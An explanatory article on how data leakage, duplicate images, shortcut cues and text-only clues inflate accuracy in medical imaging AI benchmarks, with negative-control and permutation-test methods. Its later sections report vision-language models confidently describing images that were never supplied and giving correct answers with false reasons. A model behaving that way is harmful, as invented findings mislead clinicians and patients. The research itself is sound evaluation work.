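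Recognising a patient helps a model only if the patient's labels stay the same across images. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which 6,074 patients have several X-rays. For each of these patients, all eight labels are identical on every image, even when the images come from admissions years apart. The dataset also includes 11 values from each patient's health record, and almost every patient has a unique combination. A model could therefore identify the patient from these values and copy the labels without using the image.

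Several teams have tested the same network under both kinds of split. The table gives accuracies for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from Yagis and colleagues, and for brain tumours from *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026). It also gives accuracies for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan tissue in thin layers, from *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022).

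| Task | Split by image | Split by patient or scan |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's disease (200 people) | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Brain MRI, Parkinson's disease (200 people) | 96.1% | 48.1% |
| Brain MRI, type of tumour (233 people) | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| OCT, eye disease (Srinivasan dataset) | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| OCT, eye disease (Kermany dataset, version 2) | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| OCT, breast cancer | 97.8% | 93.5% |

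The Parkinson's network looked excellent when the data were split by image, but it did no better than chance on new patients. The effect can be even larger in small datasets. With data from only 34 people, the Alzheimer's networks scored about 99% when the data were split by slice and 54–57% when they were split by person. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly under the split by person, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

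They also list nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment that clearly split their data by slice and reported accuracies of 90% to 99.9%. Leakage may not explain all of such a score, though. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to replicate a study that reported accuracies of up to 99.99%. Splitting by slice brought the results much closer to those of the original study, but the median accuracy was still only 84%.

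Splitting the data by image rather than by patient raises measured accuracy less when the task is easy, because a network that already does well on new patients has less room to improve. Even a small rise can mean that most of the measured errors have disappeared. The tumour network's error rate was 6.1% when the data were split by patient and 1.8% when they were split by image, a drop of about 70%.

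Li and Oluwadare also tried to measure what the network gained from training on slices from the test patients. They kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices with other slices from the test patients or, as a control, with slices from different patients with the same type of tumour. The same-patient slices raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one part of the data and by 0.2 in another. Slices from one patient share a brain, a scanner and a tumour location, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the network used.

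Images can share a source other than the patient. Cervical cancer datasets often contain many small pictures of cells cut from one microscope slide. In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026), accuracy on the CRIC dataset was 90.5% when the researchers split cells at random between training and test sets, and 78.4% when they kept all cells from a slide in the same set. On another dataset, SIPaKMeD, keeping cells from the same parent image together lowered accuracy only from 97.1% to 96.2%.

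### Copies of the same image

Sometimes a test image is also in the training set. The Kermany dataset of retinal scans is one of the most widely used in its field, and its second version came divided into training and test sets. Tampu and colleagues found a 92% overlap between the two. Their network scored 91.1% on the supplied split, 77.0% on a random split by image and 66.9% on a split by patient.

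Copies also spread when people merge public datasets. A popular brain tumour dataset on Kaggle, a website for sharing data, combines three older collections. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) report in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that accuracies above 98% are routine on this family of datasets, and that the Kaggle dataset contains 82.9% of the images in SARTAJ, one of its three sources. A team that trains on the Kaggle images and uses SARTAJ for external validation is therefore mostly testing on its training data.

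Developers can create copies through augmentation, which means adding rotated, flipped or otherwise altered versions of the training images. This is sound practice only after the data have been split into training and test sets. *Lung and Colon Cancer Histopathological Image Dataset (LC25000)* (2019) presents 25,000 microscope images. According to *ABCDEFGH* (2025), a project that used the lung images, the 25,000 are rotated and flipped versions of 1,250 originals, about 20 versions of each. The project used 80% of its images for training and 20% for testing. If a split like this is random, the chance that no other version of a test image is in the training set is about 0.2<sup>19</sup>, less than one in a trillion.

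Gerz (2025), in *Towards Reliable Data Augmentation in Machine Learning*, found that augmenting images of tomato diseases and rice pests before splitting the data inflated a standard detection score by up to 66 percentage points.

### Feature selection and pretraining

Test labels can leak even when no patient appears twice. Many older methods measure thousands of features in each scan and keep those that best predict the diagnosis. If developers choose the features before setting the test patients aside, the choice depends on the test labels.

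Suppose there are 40 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no features that are pure noise. By chance, about 11 features will match the diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 patients. They will also match it in about 75% of any test patients drawn from the same 40, because the features were selected using those patients. A majority vote of the 11 would be right for about 97% of the test patients, but for only half of new patients.

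Yagis and colleagues suspect this fault in several published studies, including an autism study of 280 people that reported 100% accuracy. The remedy is to select features again within each training set, without using the test patients.

The huge training collections of large models may also include public test sets, and this overlap is harder to check. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines models that answer questions about microscope slides. Their training material can include a whole written record for each test case, not just a label, so a correct answer may come from a memorised report. Training on a test image without its label or report should help a model less, but outsiders often can't tell what the training data contained. Testing on images that were never public, or that a hospital took after the model was trained, avoids the problem.

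### Small gains on a reused test set

Reusing a test set can also inflate a score, even if no test image enters training. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, all truly 90% accurate, on the same 500 test images. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 would score about 92.5% on average. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the improvements researchers report are small too.

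In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues analysed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones. Among the 126 papers on classification, the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images. Only 13% of these papers tested whether the gain was statistically significant.

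On a test set of 500 images, a gain of one percentage point means five more correct answers. Suppose only the new method is right on 25 images and only the old one is right on 20. With no prior reason to favour either method, there is still about a 23% chance that the new one is no better. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the chance is about 2%.

Christodoulou and colleagues made a similar calculation for each paper. The result depends on the reported gain, the size of the test set and how often the two models are right about the same cases. The papers rarely gave that last figure, so they estimated it from other datasets. The probability that the claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. For the 221 papers on segmentation, the shares were 53% and 25%.

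A claim with a 6% chance of being false is probably true, so this doesn't mean that 86% of the claims are false. But the calculation assumes that each paper's scores are accurate. If a team reported the best of many attempts, or if its test set leaked, the probability that its claim is false could be higher. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a one-point gain in accuracy takes a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

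### Splitting by patient and searching for copies

The most important precaution is to split the data by patient before doing anything else. Papers often don't report whether this was done. In the systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, about 31% of the studies used slices or patches of scans, but few of those that fed them to neural networks reported whether they had kept each person's images in the same split.

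Some public datasets have no patient identifiers, but it may be possible to recover them. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, matched the Kaggle tumour images to the original collections and so identified the patient for 4,846 of the 5,400 images that show tumours.

Researchers can find copies by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of the pattern of light and dark in an image, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each image. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin disease. They asked medically screened crowd workers to judge pairs of photographs, and found that about 21% of the photographs were near duplicates. These included thumbnails of other images and photographs of the same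 skin from another angle.

SelfClean, an embedding-based method, separated duplicate pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.92, and its 1,000 highest-ranked pairs were all real duplicates. Perceptual hashing did no better than chance, but it can work well on simpler copies. Hashing found nearly all of the exact, rotated and mirrored copies that Adimoolam (2026) planted in a dataset.

CleanPatrick may somewhat favour methods that use embeddings, because Gröger and colleagues also used embeddings to choose which pairs the workers saw. To check, they had people judge 450 more pairs suggested by other methods. They found 17 new duplicates, and SelfClean's AUROC hardly changed. But SelfClean had ranked only 13 of the 17 among its top 5,000 pairs, so a search with embeddings can miss some copies.

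Skin photographs vary much more than X-rays of the same body part, so a threshold for detecting duplicates that works for one may fail for the other. Vangala and colleagues found that a common hash setting flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates in a chest X-ray dataset that had none. It is also easy to miss duplicates. Duong and colleagues first found copies in the training set for 757 of the 1,600 Kaggle test images, but the number rose to 1,269, or 79%, when they also searched for mirrored and rotated copies. They inspected a sample of 130 matched pairs, and every pair showed the same image or another slice from the same examination.

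### Comparing scores with and without a copy

A test set isn't independent if the training set contains copies of its images, but finding copies doesn't establish how much they raised the score. Comparing the model's performance on test images with and without a copy in the training set can help measure this. Vangala and colleagues removed 460 test images that had a near-identical training image and rescored nine networks. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and they concluded that the networks had not benefited from memorising the copies.

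That conclusion is doubtful because their search did not cover mirrored or rotated copies. Judging by the size of the split, they used the same release of the dataset as Duong and colleagues. If so, at least 809 of the 1,140 test images they kept also had a copy in training. Many of the others shared a patient with the training set, and only 87 of the original 1,600 had no known link to it. They were mostly comparing leaked images with each other, so they would have found little difference even if leakage had helped a great deal.

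In an earlier version of their study, Duong and colleagues made a similar comparison and estimated the inflation at less than half a point. They later withdrew that estimate and trained the same models on two different splits. The first split kept together only the copies found in their first search, while the second also kept together mirrored copies, rotated copies and images from the same patient. Networks fine-tuned end to end scored 3.3 to 3.6 points lower under the second split. The drop was concentrated in images that, under the first split, had a copy or another image of the same patient in the training set. Performance on the 750 images without such a link did not clearly change.

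Comparing accuracy on test images that have a copy in training with accuracy on unlinked images can also exaggerate the effect of leakage. On the official Kaggle split, the fine-tuned networks correctly classified 98.1% to 99.6% of the test images with a copy in training, but only 29.5% to 37.2% of the 87 unlinked images. But 74 of those 87 were gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from a collection that had supplied none of the training gliomas. Their different source probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

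Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *From benchmark to user*, used matched controls to avoid this problem. They studied a program that detects six conditions in photographs of the mouth, and found that 259 of its 1,500 test images had a near duplicate in training. Removing these images changed the main score by only 0.001. That was well within the range of changes in 10,000 control trials, in each of which they removed 259 other images with similar conditions and numbers of findings. The test could still have missed an inflation of about 0.01. One likely reason for the small change is that only 22% of the duplicate pairs had identical labels on both copies, so a memorised answer was often wrong.

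### Keeping one test set unused

The final test cases must play no part in any development decision. *RIDGE*, a checklist for medical image segmentation, applies this rule to image preparation and output processing as well as training. The test set must also be large enough to support the claim being made. If developers change the model after seeing the result, they need new cases for the next final test.

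## Tests with the disease information removed

Each check described so far tests for a fault that someone already suspects, such as a chest drain or a duplicated image. A negative control can also reveal faults that nobody has thought of. Researchers remove everything that could show the disease and test the model on what remains. The AUROC should then be about 0.5. If it is higher by more than sampling error, the model has another source of information about the labels. Sampling error can be large in a small test. With 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, the AUROC of a model that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a score of 0.6 could be due to chance.

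Epidemiologists use the same idea to check studies of treatments. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* describes how they look for an association between the treatment and an outcome it can't plausibly affect. If people who had a flu vaccine also broke fewer legs, for example, they probably differed from unvaccinated people from the start. *Negative controls* warns that such a test can miss the bias it was meant to detect, or pick up a different one. Imaging tests have the same limits. A high score doesn't show what other information the model used, and a score of 0.5 rules out only the cues that were still in the image. If the mask that hides the lungs also hides the chest drain, a model that relies on drains will pass.

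### Retesting a model or training a new one

Suppose a network trained on whole chest X-rays has an AUROC of 0.90 for pneumonia. Researchers can black out the lungs and either test the same network on the altered images or train a new one on them.

| | Score well above chance | Score near chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, altered images | This network uses information from outside the lungs | It may not use such information, or the strange images may confuse it |
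| New network trained on altered images | The remaining image predicts the label, but the original network may not use that information | The remaining image holds little that a network of this kind can learn from this much data |

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran both kinds of test on 93,203 images from PadChest, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They took lung outlines from another dataset, CheXmask, and made five versions of each image. One was the whole image. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle covering them, and two kept only the outlined lungs or only the area inside the rectangle. The team trained networks on each version to detect five findings, then tested them on all five versions.

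For all five findings, the networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For fluid around the lungs (effusion), the preprint of *Mask of Truth* (Sourget and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.86 with the lungs hidden, 0.47 with only the outlined lungs visible, and 0.91 with only the rectangle visible.

Networks trained on lungs-only images had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on images of the same kind, so the lungs contain signs of effusion. The original networks scored 0.47 because they failed to use those signs when everything around the lungs was black.

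The 0.86 isn't proof of a shortcut either, because effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, and some of the fluid may lie outside the mask, as Sourget and colleagues acknowledge. An enlarged heart also lies largely outside the lung outlines. Pneumonia is a better test because it is inside the lungs. Networks trained with the whole rectangle hidden, which left little except the edges of the picture, still had an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. The edges therefore seem to contain more information than those three facts, possibly from tubes, wires and text.

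Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. The images with the lungs removed contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the networks were probably not relying on signs that a doctor would recognise. The comparison is rough, because the resident found even the whole images difficult without knowing the direction of the beam, and the researchers had picked the images according to the model's output.

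If the networks trained without lungs had learned cues specific to PadChest, they should perform poorly on other datasets. On ChestX-ray14 their AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. However, the ChestX-ray14 images were unmasked, so the networks trained on masked images were tested on a different kind of image as well as a different dataset.

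### When the mask gives the answer away

A mask that follows the edge of an organ preserves the organ's outline. A collapsed lung has a different shape from a healthy one, so a model may still be able to detect the collapse from the shape of the blacked-out area.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.72 on brain scans and 0.69 on the same scans reduced to pure black and white, which leaves mostly the outline of the brain. The 0.69 came from one of three brightness thresholds, and the AUROC at the other two was only 0.53. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the black-and-white scans may still show some real signs of disease.

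Sourget and colleagues found a related problem in Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUROCs of 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when the mask was a rectangle. With only the outlined disc visible, the AUROC was 0.78, which suggests that the network used the right anatomy. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The network had apparently learned to associate a large disc with glaucoma, although doctors use the disc's proportions, not its size. Hiding the disc could not have revealed this, because the mask also hid the misleading cue.

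A rectangle fitted to the lungs hides their shape but still shows their size. Hiding the same area in every image, large enough to cover the largest patient's lungs, is safer. Another check is to train a network on the masks alone. If it scores as well as a network trained on the masked images, the outline is enough to explain the result.

Researchers can also enlarge the mask in steps, in case disease extends beyond its edge. When Sourget and colleagues did this, the score for pneumonia stayed above chance until they had hidden the entire image. Even this test doesn't rule out every effect of illness. A patient who has been ill for months may have thin shoulders, and a network could learn to use them even though they aren't a sign of pneumonia.

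### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Another kind of control leaves the image unaltered and trains a model to predict something the image shouldn't contain. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The X-rays, more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study whose participants had also answered questions about their diet.

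The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports these figures as AUROCs, while ZME Science reports them as accuracies of 73% and 63%. The difference matters because a program that always gave the more common answer could be 73% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

The researchers then looked for the source of the information. According to ZME Science, networks could predict a patient's sex from the X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. They could also predict the make of the X-ray machine and the year of the scan. The same group had earlier found, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between sites. A network that recognises the site therefore has some information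 about its patients.

To remove the cues, the researchers standardised the images and tried to eliminate differences between sites and manufacturers, but the networks learned other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, describes these attempts as only marginally successful.

The Dartmouth researchers cautioned that a network's ability to learn a variable doesn't mean that a network trained for another task uses it. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* goes further than the evidence when it reports that the networks relied on variables such as sex, race and location.

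A knee also contains some information about beer drinking, because men's and women's knees differ and so do their drinking habits. Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and half of the women and a quarter of the men avoid beer. Women then make up 67% of the people who avoid beer and 40% of those who drink it, so a program that detected only sex would have an AUROC of about 0.63. Body weight could add to this. Some of the 0.73 may therefore come from real anatomy rather than from scanners or markers. To find out how much, researchers could fit a simple model that predicts who avoids beer from age, sex, race, weight and site, and see whether the network does any better.

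*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for epidemiologists, recommends stating the suspected bias in advance and choosing a control that the same bias affects. Diet is a weak control by that standard. If arthritis varies between sites much more than beer drinking does, recognising the site could help a network far more in predicting arthritis than in predicting beer drinking. The beer result shows that such cues exist in these X-rays, but it can't show how much they add to an arthritis model's score. A better control would be a trait unrelated to the knee that varies between sites about as much as arthritis does.

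### Models too simple to see the disease

A third approach is to give a model information that should be too little to recognise the disease, such as only the image's average colour, its width and height, or the patient's age and sex. With benchmarks that ask questions about images, researchers can even leave the image out. A high score means that the benchmark is easy for reasons unrelated to the disease, or that the disease is much easier to recognise than people thought.

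In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) tried this on a popular collection of microscope images from patients with bowel cancer. The task is to sort small patches of tissue into nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour. The dataset has 100,000 training patches and 7,180 test patches from 50 other patients, so the scores shouldn't be affected by the same patient appearing in both sets.

| What the classifier used | Test accuracy |
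|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 11.1% |
| Average red, green and blue | 53.8% |
| Colour histogram (48 numbers) | 82.2% |
| Features from a network trained on everyday photographs | 92.2% |
| Small network trained on the tissue patches | 97.7% |

The histogram records how much of each shade a patch contains, but not the shape or arrangement of the cells. It was still enough to classify more than four in five patches correctly. The small network did better than every earlier model that Ignatov and Malivenko list, including much larger ones designed for pathology.

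Some of the colour information reflects real differences in tissue. Pathologists stain tissue so that cell nuclei turn purple, which makes a patch packed with immune cells darker than a patch of fat. The 82.2% is therefore not all artefact, but it is a better baseline than random guessing for judging the 97.7%. The comparison also varies by class. The histogram identified every background patch, but only 46% of the patches of connective tissue around tumours. The small network identified 81% of those, so its result on this class is a better measure of its ability to recognise tissue than its overall score.

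Other differences between the classes have no biological meaning. Ignatov and Malivenko estimated that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, was much heavier for many patches of fat and background than for debris or normal bowel lining. Faulty colour processing had also turned almost half of the debris patches in the test set an unnatural blue.

To see whether trained models depended on such features, they compressed the test images further. At the heaviest setting, DeepCMorph, a large pathology model, fell from 97.0% to 88.1% accuracy, while the small network fell only from 97.7% to 96.0%. They took this as a sign that large models rely more on low-level image quality. That may be right, but heavy compression also destroys real detail. They had also trained the small network on images with added noise, blur and colour changes, which probably made it less sensitive to any image damage.

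Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, followed this up with a sample of 13,500 patches. A classifier given only colour measurements was 82.3% accurate on the original colours. Each of six standard methods for evening out the stain lowered its accuracy only to between 77.3% and 81.3%.

They then trained an ordinary network on the patches, which was 91.0% accurate in colour and 89.5% accurate in black and white. Colour alone is therefore enough to classify most of the patches, but a network without it does almost as well. However, the black-and-white network could still use brightness, and training and test patches probably came from some of the same slides.

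Rodrigues and colleagues tested compression separately by training classifiers on measurements of image distortion. These classifiers were 55.4% accurate on the published version of the dataset. Accuracy was 40.0% when the researchers kept only the finest detail, where compression artefacts are strongest, and 56.7% when they removed it. They concluded that compression artefacts alone can't explain the differences between classes. That seems fair, but 40% is far better than the roughly 14% expected from always naming the most common class. Fine detail therefore contains some information about the class, which a network could combine with other cues.

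### Shuffling the labels

The last control keeps the images and breaks their connection to the labels. Researchers shuffle the labels at random among the patients, repeat the whole process of building and testing the model, and record the score. They do this many times. The shuffled scores show what the process produces when there is nothing to learn, and comparing the real score with them is called a permutation test. The p-value is

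$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

For example, if 4 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The formula adds 1 because the real labels are one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With 19 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.05. If a network takes a day to train, 999 shuffles would take almost three years on one machine, but even a few can show whether the shuffled scores are close to chance.

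The average AUROC on shuffled labels is often more useful than the p-value. An average of 0.5 means the process probably doesn't leak, but an average of 0.8 means something is wrong with it, even if the p-value is good. Yagis and colleagues ran this kind of test on brain scans. Their networks scored far above 50% on random labels, which exposed the fault in splitting the data by slice.

The shuffling test works only if the labels are shuffled before any step that uses them. In the earlier example of 40 patients and 10,000 meaningless features, choosing the best features before setting the test patients aside gave an accuracy of about 97%. If researchers shuffle the labels and then choose the features again, they will get about 97% again and discover the leak. If they shuffle the labels but keep the features they had already chosen, accuracy falls to about 50%, and the original 97% looks like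 a real result.

Researchers also need to shuffle the labels by patient, so that all images of one person share the same label. If they shuffle image by image, recognising a patient no longer helps the network predict the label, and the shuffled scores will be near chance even if the real score depends entirely on repeated patients.

A permutation test doesn't normally detect shortcut features. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to chest drains as well as their link to the disease. A program that detects only drains would therefore do much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones and get a very low p-value.

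Shuffling labels within groups can solve this for recorded cues. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network trained on images from two hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 for pneumonia, and a program given only the hospital had 0.861. If researchers shuffled the labels separately within each hospital, each would keep its own pneumonia rate, and a network trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which hospital had more pneumonia. It should then score about 0.86, which is a much fairer comparison for 0.931 than 0.5. The same method works for scanner, ward or age group, as long as each group contains enough patients with and without the disease.

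## Models that answer imaging questions without the image

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. Developers often test them on multiple-choice questions about scans. Each question comes with one or more images and a list of possible answers, and may include the patient's history. The model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the answer recorded as correct. Running the same test without the images serves as a negative control, because any accuracy above chance must then come from the text or from the model having been trained on the question.

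Suppose a question describes a tall young smoker with sudden chest pain and breathlessness and asks what his X-ray shows. A medical student could pick "collapsed lung" without looking at the X-ray.

### Clues in the wording

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,706 questions from six medical datasets. Across 13 configurations of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. They also built a program to guess the answer from the options and the dataset's name. On one dataset, MedThinkVQA, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

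One reason models can answer without the image is that question writers tend to word the correct answer more precisely than the wrong ones, which makes it longer. Wang and colleagues took 306 questions with this flaw and reworded some of the wrong options to even out the lengths, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the reworded wrong options more often and the untouched ones less often, so the questions hadn't just become harder overall. But the rewording may also have made the changed options more plausible.

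A yes-or-no question can give the answer away by naming the finding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model the text of 452 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. It scored 91.8%, more than the vision-language models that did use the images. Every X-ray showed the finding in question, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On a larger set that included X-rays without the finding, the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity was 49.4%, which is chance.

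### Six benchmarks without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) first tested leading models with 200 questions about images that weren't attached. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. Google's Gemini-3-Pro reported an acute stroke on a brain scan that didn't exist. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

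They then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist exam questions). Their mirage score is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and the medical ones were at the upper end.

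These percentages overstate how much models can answer from the text, because they include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in this test were all yes-or-no, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the score expected by chance from both results gives a fairer comparison. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy but only 52% of its accuracy above chance.

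The mirage scores are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. But they also list how many questions each model answered correctly without images, and for Gemini-3-Pro these counts amount to 32.1% on MicroVQA and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. With images it scored 68.8% and 77.8%, so the gain from images was larger than the accuracy from text alone. The counts may come from a separate run. Either way, text alone accounted for much of the accuracy, though perhaps less for the strongest model than the headline figure suggests.

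They also trained a much smaller, text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out ReXVQA questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-ray supposedly showed.

This result doesn't show that frontier models answer in the same way. The small model was trained on the benchmark's own training questions, which the radiologists had not studied, and it could learn links between wording and answers that also held in the held-out questions. But a model with no images can take first place on ReXVQA, so ranking first is not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

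### Guessing and assuming

The result of an image-free test depends on what the researchers tell the model. Asadi and colleagues compared two versions of the test on GPT-5.1. In the first, they left out the image and asked the question as usual. In the second, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in the second version in most question categories.

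The researchers suggest that a model that assumes an image is there draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings, and an instruction to guess could change its answers for other reasons, such as by making it more cautious. Whatever the explanation, benchmark makers often tell a model to guess when they look for questions it can answer without the image, and they will probably miss some.

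Refusing to answer without an image is the right behaviour in a clinic, but it also makes a benchmark look more dependent on images than it is. A model that refuses scores zero, even if the text would have been enough.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing a group of models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model on all the questions without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
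2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then also remove the test questions that it answers correctly.
4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

They applied it to three models, skipping the optional third step. It removed 77.0% of MicroVQA and 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM. The table gives accuracies, with the middle column calculated from the published counts.

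| Benchmark and model | All questions, with images | All questions, no images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

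On MicroVQA, the models did about as well on the remaining questions as random guessing among five options would. This doesn't show that they can't read microscope images at all, because step 2 also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. The remaining questions are therefore disproportionately ones where the text points to a wrong answer, and a model that ignored the images and always repeated its text-based answers would score zero on them.

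The cleaning also tends to keep questions whose stored answer is wrong, because models rarely choose that answer. If 5% of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions had wrong stored answers and nearly all of these were kept, they would make up about a fifth of the 240 questions that remained. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM and the general benchmark MMMU-Pro. On both, the second and third models swapped places and Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. The new gaps were about 10 questions out of 514 and 5 out of 428, which could easily be due to chance.

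### Changing the options and the image

Topol (2026) described stress tests of frontier models that he and his colleagues had published in *Nature Medicine*, and concluded that the models weren't ready for medical use. Some of the tests used image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5 answered 67.56% of the NEJM questions correctly, compared with 80.89% with them. On the JAMA questions, its accuracy was 82.91% without the images and 86.59% with them.

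The team then selected NEJM questions that can't be answered properly without the image, and changed the answer options. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on these questions, where chance is 20%.

| Change to the options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced by "unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

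In the last row, GPT-5 without the image fell to chance when the original wrong options were replaced, so those options must have helped it find the right one. With the image, it did much better after the replacement, probably because the original wrong options were diagnoses that look similar on the scan and the new ones were easier to rule out.

The removal of a wrong option is enough to explain the rise in accuracy with "unknown", and is a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that models exploit patterns to eliminate options. If GPT-5's wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, removing one would make it choose a different option on about 16% of questions. If it then chose correctly at its usual rate among the remaining options, its accuracy would rise by about seven points, slightly more than it did.

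Another test replaced the image in each question with one that fitted a different option, so the correct answer changed while the text stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which was still far above chance. The model may have learned some of the original image-answer pairs in training, or the substitute images may have been less typical of their diagnosis.

The team also read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers came with false reasons, including descriptions of features that weren't in the image. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered most models' accuracy on the NEJM questions.

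### The patient's history is real evidence

Clinicians also use the patient's history, so some accuracy without the image is legitimate. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the stress tests judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text. Wang and colleagues therefore count a clue as a shortcut only if it bypasses what the question is meant to test. Age may be essential to one diagnosis and irrelevant to another, but the length of an answer option is never clinically relevant.

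A correct answer based on the clinical history doesn't show that a model can read images. A useful measure of image reading is the share of its text-only errors that the model corrects when given the image. GPT-5 was wrong on 32.4% of the NEJM questions without images and 19.1% with them, a net reduction of 41%. On the JAMA questions the reduction was 22%. Both total scores are above 80%, but the NEJM score is stronger evidence of image reading.

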